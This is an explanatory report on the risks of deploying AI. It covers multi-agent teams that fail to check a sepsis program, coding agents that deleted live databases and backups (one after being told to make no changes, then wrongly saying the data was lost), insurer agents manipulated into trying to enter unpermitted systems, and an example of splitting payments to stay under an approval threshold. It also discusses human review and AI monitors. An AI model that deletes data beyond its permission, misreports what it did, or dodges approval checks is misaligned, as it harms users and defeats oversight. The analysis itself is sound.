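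A laboratory with more ideas than it can handle can ask its AI for fewer. Peer review is harder to protect from overload because many laboratories share it. Universities send their papers to the same journals, whose reviewers are mostly unpaid, and no single laboratory gains much by submitting fewer papers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and also discusses how to sustain peer review.

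AI can sometimes shorten the queue of work waiting to be checked. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women in which AI helped radiologists read breast scans that two people would normally read. AI cut the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure. The hospitals used AI at the stage that was short of people, and the trial measured cancers found as well as time saved.

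### Why a team of agents may check less than one

Senior staff can deal with a queue only if they know they are responsible for it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group can each leave a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in teams of AI agents.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a patient with untreated sepsis dies. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the required 27 of them would bring the average cost to $1,445 even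 if everyone else was discharged. The agents had to choose between saving lives and keeping costs down.

Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. A second task was to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which half were misinformation and the most popular articles were mostly false. The table shows how much lower teams scored on safety than single agents, in percentage points. The sepsis score is the share of cases the program caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

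| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases than a single agent's program did. On the news task, the same model had the smallest gap between team and single agent. So a firm can't predict how a team of agents will behave from the model's capability, from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

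In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it if they did notice. Each coder had finished its own part and tended to treat the whole program as someone else's responsibility. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. When Srinivasan and colleagues took into account whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points, which is small enough to be chance.

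That is fairly strong evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but it has weaknesses. Another Claude model judged from the agents' records who had tested or ignored what. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for every finding. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to fix the sepsis teams. A group chat helped the two strongest models somewhat, but not reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not close it either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked much better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable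 fix combined a safety lead with written safety requirements, which the manager drew up before dividing the work.

The written statement seems to work differently. It made agents more cautious in their own part of the program but did not make them test more or find more harm. A firm that only circulates a safety policy may therefore get more careful work on each part and still have nobody checking the whole.

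The simulated teams were small, were all built on one company's models, and had goals that nobody could have met. The comparison with a single agent also doesn't show what the right choice was, since a program that treats every patient would catch all the sepsis cases, but at four times the target cost. The findings are about single teams, and nobody has shown that they hold in real offices. But many firms might buy the same ready-made team of agents, and if it lacked a safety lead, every firm's copy would lack one too.

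### When agents damage live systems

Employers often want AI agents to stick to their own part of a job. An agent that takes the initiative can quickly do damage if it has access to systems that customers depend on. Several firms and users have described such accidents.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed what had happened and called it unacceptable. He said Replit would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a development database could not reach a live one.

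In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business the previous December, after engineers let it make changes and it chose to delete and recreate part of a system. Amazon blamed "user error" rather than AI, saying that an engineer's access rights were broader than they should have been and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said that the interruption affected only one service in one region, which shows customers what they are spending. Afterwards Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems.

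Both accounts of the Amazon case can be true. The access rights were too broad, and the agent took a drastic step that those rights allowed. A firm that blames such an accident only on user error may fix the access rights and never ask whether its agents choose drastic steps too readily, while a firm that blames only the agent may leave the same access open to the next agent.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online school for data engineers, wrote in early 2026 that he had let Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, manage his cloud servers, and that it had deleted the school's live site. He said it also deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a surviving copy and restored it about a day later. Grigorev blamed himself for relying on the agent too much, and went back to reviewing its plans and running any command that deletes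 things himself.

Nobody knows how common such accidents are, because firms rarely have to report them and agents that work properly don't get news coverage. Each of these accidents damaged a single organisation or service, but an agent with the same freedom inside the shared systems of a large cloud company could interrupt thousands of businesses at once.

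## How far can a deployment be undone?

Jason Lemkin and Alexey Grigorev both got their deleted data back because copies had survived. Most of what changes when an organisation puts AI to work can't be restored from a backup, and switching the system off only prevents new mistakes.

Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can undo a deployment and its effects. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) treats possible irreversibility as one of four marks of a systemic risk. The others are large scale, harm to groups or institutions that exceeds the sum of individual losses, and connections that let a failure spread unpredictably.

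### What stays changed after the system is off

Suppose the bakery's bank discovers on a Friday that its system has been cutting the credit lines of sound businesses for six months, and switches it off that afternoon. On Monday it can restore the limits and refund the charges for bounced payments.

Completed transactions with outsiders are harder to undo, because the other party has to give something back. After the Flash Crash of 2010, exchanges cancelled only trades at the most extreme prices, so an investor who had sold at half the earlier price had to bear the loss. When Knight Capital asked to cancel its mistaken trades in 2012, the exchanges cancelled those in only six stocks.

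The bakery's owner may meanwhile have dismissed an assistant, borrowed elsewhere at 30% interest or given up the lease. The bank can pay compensation, but the owner can't get the shop back if it has been let to another tenant.

The bank may also no longer be able to do the job the old way. Some of its credit officers have left, and the others may be out of practice, as the studies of deskilling in doctors suggest. Its recent repayment records are a poor guide to the firms the system turned away.

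Other businesses have adjusted too. The mill has given the bakery's delivery slot to a new customer. A bank that goes back to human loan officers may have to charge more for its loans if its rivals still use a similar system and have lower costs.

Finally, some people now depend on the system. The bank has promised its shareholders the savings, a manager has won a promotion for them, and a supplier has a five-year contract. Some customers also benefit, such as firms that got a higher limit within minutes. All of them will have reason to oppose removing the system, even if it does more harm than good.

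### Why it can pay to wait

Economists worked out how to value reversibility by thinking about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), asked when to develop an unspoiled area, given that the wilderness can't be restored afterward. If the decision-maker expects to learn more, preserving the area for now has an extra benefit, known as option value, because it keeps the choice open. Claude Henry reached a similar result in "Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty" (1974).

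The same reasoning applies to a public agency that is considering whether to use a new claims system for two periods. The system brings a gain of 10 per period, but there is a 20% chance that it will cause a loss of 100 in the second period instead. In the first three rows of the table, the agency learns which will happen before the second period begins. In the last row, it can find out only by using the system, so it tries the system on a tenth of its claims and can't withdraw it from those.

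| Choice | First period | Second period if harmless (80%) | Second period if harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy irreversibly | 10 | 10 | −100 | 10 + 8 − 20 = −2 |
| Deploy reversibly | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 + 8 + 0 = 18 |
| Wait for one period | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 + 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Run an irreversible pilot | 1 | 10 | −10 | 1 + 8 − 2 = 7 |

Waiting can be better even if the irreversible system looks worthwhile. If the chance of harm is 15%, deploying irreversibly is worth 10 + 8.5 − 15, or 3.5, while waiting is worth 8.5. An agency that compared only the expected gains and losses of deploying would go ahead.

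Deploying now can be better than waiting even if reversal has a cost. If the chance of harm is 20% and undoing the system costs 30, an agency that deploys now gets 18 − 0.2 × 30, or 12, which is more than it would get by waiting. Deploying now remains better until the cost of reversal reaches 50, or five times the gain from one period.

The pilot is worth 7 only if it is certain to reveal a harmful system. If it would miss half of harmful systems, a clean result would not justify expanding, and the pilot would lose 0.2 on average. The pilot is worth running only if it would expose a harmful system at least 61% of the time. A small pilot can easily meet that condition if the harm is a wrong decision on an individual claim. It is much less likely to reveal a harm that appears only when many organisations use similar systems.

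### Collingridge's dilemma

The two-period example assumes that the agency learns what it needs to know while it can still act on it. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this often doesn't happen. When a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, a British Royal Commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time congestion and exhaust fumes were obvious problems, people had built suburbs and industries around the car.

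Collingridge thought that control was still possible. He recommended choosing technologies whose faults people can find quickly and correct cheaply, even if a less flexible alternative looks somewhat better at the start.

The design of AI itself may become hard to change. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares AI with nuclear power, where military needs shaped early reactor choices. If firms and researchers develop only a few kinds of AI, a regulator who later finds a fault in them may have no safer kind to switch to. Gans therefore suggests that governments pay for research on alternatives before anyone needs them.

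### Should the economy adopt AI slowly?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument about waiting to a whole economy. In its model, industries can switch one by one to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some industries could not then switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

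In one illustration, the initial chance that the technology is dangerous is 20%, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. Half of the industries that use it could not switch back. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best plan reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and after almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher.

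In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume the damage grows along with the technology's power. Faster growth makes a disaster worse for industries that can't switch back, while the loss from a delay is relatively small compared with the technology's very large long-run benefits. This holds only if the damage in an industry would exceed what the technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, a better technology should spread faster.

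In the model, unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could slow adoption by taxing use, or temporarily bar the technology from the industries where it could do the most harm. They acknowledge that their parameter values are very uncertain, so the 40- and 60-year figures are not a timetable for AI.

The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning", and his main objection is that many harms appear only in real use. A laboratory test of an AI tutor might show whether it gives correct answers, but not how a generation of pupils would study if they all had one. If the harm appears only in use and firms can withdraw the system, society learns nothing about the harm by waiting, and faster adoption brings both the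 benefits and the warnings sooner.

If firms can't withdraw the technology, Gans's answer depends on what people believe at the start. Those who expect it to do more good than harm should adopt it more slowly than they otherwise would. Those who expect more harm than good would otherwise never adopt it, but may have reason to try it on a small scale, as in the last row of the table. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article by Gans for general readers, also recommends more small experiments instead of a pause.

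But Gans assumes in his model that the chance of exposing a harmful system equals the share of the economy that uses it, so a pilot at a tenth of full scale has only a 10% chance of exposing it. Under that assumption, and with the gains and losses in the table, no irreversible trial of any size would be worth running. To be worthwhile, a small experiment needs either close monitoring that finds harm sooner than Gans assumes, or some way to withdraw the system.

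Delay also harms people, who are harder to identify than those harmed by a bad system. In the Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than those without it. If other hospitals got the same result, screening 100,000 women without AI would miss about 140 cancers that doctors could have found with it.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest where a system would be hard to withdraw and people can learn about its dangers without using it. An office can try an AI note-taker for a month and then drop it, so it has little reason to wait. A government moving a whole country's benefit payments to an automatic system has more reason to wait, because one mistake can affect hundreds of thousands of people. Two governments did something close to this in the 2010s, when they let software that had flagged suspicious cases decide them instead.

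### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread those wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits could therefore appear to have earned $500 in every week, including those when she said she had no work.

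MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't reply within ten days, it recorded fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, so a person accused of wrongly taking $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. The agency also had MiDAS search six years of old claims, some from 2007, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports.

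The automatic findings continued until August 2015. In those 23 months, MiDAS produced 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The state's first review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017), and the full review later found 85%. Robert Charette explained in "Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System" (2018) that the 85% covers the 40,195 cases the computer decided alone. In the other 22,589, where staff had some part, 44% of the accusations were wrong. These figures imply about 44,000 false accusations.

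A very small pilot would have exposed this problem. Anyone who carefully checked ten of the fully automatic accusations would have found eight or nine false ones on average.

The agency announced refunds of $20.8 million in August 2017. By then it had taken people's wages and tax refunds, and some of them had filed for bankruptcy. Claimants had sued for compensation in 2015. The state fought the case until October 2022, when it agreed to pay $20 million after losing in the Michigan Supreme Court. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended.

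About 3,000 people shared that money, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). This comes to less than $7,000 each, before legal fees. According to the AI Incident Database, people qualified only if the state had seized their wages or other assets on or after 9 March 2015. Someone whose wages were seized a year earlier could get a refund but no share of the settlement. The state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, said the payment "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced" (InsuranceNewsNet, *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency*).

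Michigan stopped the automatic accusations but kept the software. In October 2022 the agency's director said changes to the "decade-old" system were still to come, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State of Michigan announces settlement of civil rights class action* (2022).

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its welfare agency had long compared what benefit recipients reported with Tax Office records. When the two differed, staff investigated, often by asking employers for details, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. The scheme Australians called Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. Under it, the agency dropped most of this checking and sent out about 20,000 letters a week.

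The scheme's central rule was to divide a person's annual income by 26 and treat the result as her income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half had an annual income of A$26,000. Robodebt treated her as earning A$1,000 in each fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden income while on benefits. She then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she couldn't, or didn't reply, the agency demanded repayment.

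The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change the rule for everyone else. It kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

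By then the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis, and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. Some of them may have been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones.

The government returned the money and cancelled the unpaid debts. It also paid A$112 million in a settlement that Murphy approved in 2021, less than A$300 for each person who had paid. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. The commission also uncovered new evidence about what officials had known, and in September 2025, almost six years after giving up averaging, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

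Robodebt and MiDAS both relied on arithmetic that a clerk could have done by hand. A modern LLM might well do better, since it could read payslips and detect that somebody had worked for only half the year. But the most damaging choices both agencies made were to treat a failure to respond as evidence against the accused and to take money before anyone had looked at the case. Those choices would be just as easy to make with an LLM.

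Robodebt also shows that an agency may not act on bad news, although the two-period example assumes it will. The government could have stopped the scheme at any time after Carney's first ruling, but it had already counted the expected savings in its budget. If an agency has a 30% chance of withdrawing a system it knows to be harmful, deploying reversibly is worth 10 + 8 − 0.2 × 0.7 × 100, or 4, which is half the value of waiting. Deploying is better than waiting only if that chance is above 50%. Waiting for more information also helps only if the agency acts on it, and Australian officials had the legal advice before Robodebt began.

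### Firms that brought people back

Some businesses have reversed automation much faster. In late July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI*. The staff's union said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. The bank reversed the decision in August and apologised. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports that the 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to another role in the bank or take redundancy.

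This reversal worked because it came within weeks, before the bank had lost most of the workers' knowledge, and because a union disputed the bank's figures. The bank continued to pursue automation. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports another round of cuts, though automation directly affected only six of the jobs.

The payments company Klarna is the most famous example, but its reversal was small. In 2024 it said its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* puts the savings at about $40 million a year. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said the focus on cost had led to "lower quality" and that customers would always be able to reach a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the new hiring scheme had two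 agents at that point, and that Klarna still called itself "AI-first". Klarna had also never stopped using human agents, and its contractors still employed a few thousand of them, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

McDonald's could undo its deployment even more easily. It tried AI ordering at some of its American drive-throughs for three years, then ended the trial. Ivanova mentions a customer who got an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. Staff had kept taking orders in the rest of the chain, so the company still had the people and procedures it needed.

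Ford took years to rebuild the engineering expertise it had lost. It had hoped that AI would solve its quality problems, but its automated systems and 900 AI cameras missed defects that experienced engineers caught. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* reports that Ford hired 350 veterans over three years, who now also retrain the AI. According to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, Ford vice-president Charles Poon said the company had not preserved experienced engineers' knowledge before many of them left. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that Ford led a major quality ranking in 2026 for the first time in 16 years.

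Ford's own figure for these engineers covers people it hired or promoted, according to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026). Some of them may never have left, although headlines described them as "rehired". Ford also credits AI with part of the improvement in quality.

Surveys suggest that reversals are common, but their estimates differ. The recruitment company Robert Half found that just under a third of American and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later hired for the same or a similar one, according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026). For *AI-led layoffs* (2026), Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources staff whose organisations had laid people off, and about two thirds said their organisations had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles. Careerminds sells services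 to firms that dismiss staff, and Robert Half earns money when firms hire, so both benefit from the idea that firms handle AI layoffs badly.

The Careerminds survey also asked what rehiring had cost:

| Result of cutting and then restoring jobs | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Rehiring cost more than the cuts had saved | 30.9% |
| The costs and savings cancelled out | 42.4% |
| The organisation still came out ahead | 26.7% |

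(The company's heading gives the share of organisations that lost money as 75%, but this wrongly includes those that broke even.) These figures leave out lost productivity and customers. About a third of respondents also said they lost critical skills when people left.

Some of the harm falls on the workers too. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that many people don't want to return to an employer that dismissed them, and that those who consider it ask for more money. Firms also have reasons to reverse quietly, since shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts. The published cases may therefore leave out many reversals, as well as firms that regret a change but can't afford to undo it.

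Many employers have avoided the problem by keeping their staff. In a Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026).

The firms that did reverse could hire people because few other employers were looking for the same people at the time. If a fault in a widely used lending model forced twenty banks to go back to human credit officers in the same month, they would all compete for the same few thousand people, some of whom would have retired or changed careers. Most of the banks' plans for going back would fail, even if each plan was sensible on its own.

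## Can people oversee systems that act faster and more often than they can check?

If a deployment is hard to undo, it is better to catch its mistakes before they take effect. Many organisations give this job to a person, such as a credit officer who must approve each cut to a firm's credit line. To stop a wrongful cut to a bakery's credit line, she has to notice that something is odd about the case and know enough about the bakery and the system to tell that the cut is wrong. She also needs time to investigate, the authority to refuse, and the willingness to do so when her manager wants the queue cleared by five o'clock.

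Oversight can fail if any one of these five conditions is missing. Knight Capital's staff had 97 warning emails before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Terry Carney understood what was wrong with Robodebt, but his rulings bound the government only in the cases before him. If each condition holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five hold only 59% of the time.

### The review load

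Suppose a bank's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and officers spend 30 seconds checking each one. The checks take about 83 hours, so the bank needs about 12 people doing nothing else for seven hours a day. If 1% of the decisions are faulty and the officers catch 70% of those, they stop 70 faulty decisions a day and let 30 through.

The officers will also reject some sound decisions. If they reject 2% of the 9,900 sound ones, they will block 198 a day, almost three times the number of faulty ones they stop. Their managers may then press them to reject fewer.

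Catching 70% is about what people managed in a well-known experiment. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

So a better AI system can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. If only 0.1% of the bank's decisions were faulty, each of the 12 officers would see less than one faulty decision a day, and the officers might catch only 40% of the faulty decisions. The bank would still be better off, because six errors a day would get through instead of 30.

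AI agents give people more to check because one task can involve many actions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. If each of the bank's 10,000 daily decisions took 100 steps, checking every step for 30 seconds would take more than 8,000 hours a day.

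### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. This includes taking over when the automation fails, which is often the hardest part of the job, so operators need more skill than before even though they get less practice.

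Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch a machine well. Laboratory studies had found that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. If a computer decides faster than people and uses more information, they can't check its answer by working it out themselves and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

The second problem probably matters more in a bank. A plant operator may wait months for an emergency, while a credit officer who checks 800 cases a day comes across about eight faulty ones if the system gets 1% wrong. But she can't work out in 30 seconds why the system scored the bakery as it did.

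Bainbridge recommended that operators spend some time controlling the plant by hand, or practise on a simulator. Responding to an FSB consultation in 2026, AI Standards Lab argued that staff lose the skills they need for oversight as a firm adopts more AI, and similarly suggested regularly testing how well they perform without it. The evidence on doctors' deskilling is too mixed to show how fast skills decline, which is a reason to do the tests.

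### Do people follow bad advice?

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students carry out tasks in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that told them when to act. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew that only the instruments were always right.

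Wrong suggestions from AI can mislead experts too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group classified 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group classified 82% and 46% correctly.

People and AI can also do better together than either does alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that the two together tended to beat either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when people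 were worse at it. This is presumably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice.

In experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. A bank whose system is already more accurate than its officers may therefore lose accuracy by letting them overrule it. The bank may still want officers to catch rare, very expensive mistakes, but the experiments mostly measured ordinary accuracy and provide little evidence on how well people do this.

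### Approving a coding agent's requests

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may well have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were rubber-stamping them. To know how well users were checking, we would need the share of harmful requests that they approved, which can't be worked out from the overall rate.

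Another Anthropic study, published a month earlier, found that new users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. This may be sensible for software that they can test before release, but it is riskier for commands that take effect at once, like the one that deleted Alexey Grigorev's database and its backups.

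### Laws and guidance that call for a human

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also concluded that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to use flawed systems. An agency can answer any complaint about its algorithm by pointing to the person who signs off on the result, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and let the public review that evidence.

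Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design what it calls high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, override them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't set how many decisions someone must check or how many errors they must catch. It is stricter about identifying people from biometric data at a distance, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

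The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk list includes hiring, public benefits and credit scoring of individuals, but not trading. A system that cuts the credit line of a bakery run as a company would probably fall outside it too.

Financial regulators have been more open about the limits of human oversight. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that Bank of England and FSB executives thought overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop. In draft guidance published in June, the FSB acknowledged that real-time human monitoring of agents becomes impractical as firms use more of them. It also listed the belief that human involvement ensures effective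 oversight as a common misconception.

The final version came out on 15 October. It contains 12 voluntary practices, four on governing AI across a firm and eight on managing each system, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). One of its case studies shows why the FSB worries about agents. When a large life insurer tested AI agents, people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

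The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. It now says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This change seems right, since a manager who supervised an agent like a new recruit might expect it to ask before doing something drastic.

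In Britain, the FCA's approach of November 2026 focuses on agents that do more than give information. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that its main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments "at speed and scale". Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) adds that technology companies could come under financial regulation as their agents gain such powers. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits.

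A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for what its AI agents do, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). This gives managers a reason to pay for good controls, and it is harder to evade than a rule that someone must click "approve". But a manager who is responsible for 10,000 decisions a day still can't check them all, so accountability helps only if it leads the firm to find another way to catch errors.

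### What else could a bank do with 83 hours?

The FSB's draft describes several alternatives to approving every decision, and Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) likewise propose choosing the form of oversight according to risk. The bank could check a random sample of decisions, check only the largest, or have a second AI system pick out suspicious ones. The table compares these uses of the same 83 hours. It assumes that officers catch 70% of faulty decisions in 30 seconds and 95% if they have at least five minutes, and that large and small decisions are equally likely to be faulty. (All the figures are invented.)

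| What officers check | Decisions checked | Time for each | Faulty ones among them | Faulty ones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 30 seconds | 100 | 70 |
| A random sample | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| The largest decisions | 500 | 10 minutes | 5 | About 5 |
| Decisions flagged by a good AI monitor | 500 | 10 minutes | 80 | 76 |
| Decisions flagged by a monitor that shares many of the system's errors | 500 | 10 minutes | 30 | 28 or 29 |

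Checking a random sample of decisions stops few errors, but it is the best way to estimate how many there are. If officers find ten faulty decisions in 1,000, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 2%. But suppose the system makes a serious mistake only with firms that close for the winter, and handles five of them a day. The officers would see one of these cases about every other day, among 1,000 others, and might never notice the pattern.

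Checking the largest decisions makes sense if a few of them account for most of the money at risk. It would not have helped people in Michigan, where the MiDAS system made tens of thousands of false accusations, each involving a fairly small sum. An agent that needs approval for payments above £10,000 can also avoid the check by splitting £27,000 into three payments of £9,000. In another response to the FSB, Ramasamy S pointed out that several low-risk components can together produce a high-risk action, and proposed technical limits on what a whole system may do on its own. For instance, a bank could require approval once the day's cuts totalled more than £1 million, however small each one was.

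Some firms let the AI decide when a person should check its work, for example when its confidence in an answer is low. Shankar S objected in a response to the FSB that such oversight isn't independent of the system it oversees. If the system is confident but wrong, no one will be asked to check the answer.

An AI monitor can read everything, and in the table a good one does better than officers who check every decision themselves. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some securities regulators are already experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, which they call "AI as a judge". Anthropic has published figures for one such monitor, a Claude model that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so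 few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

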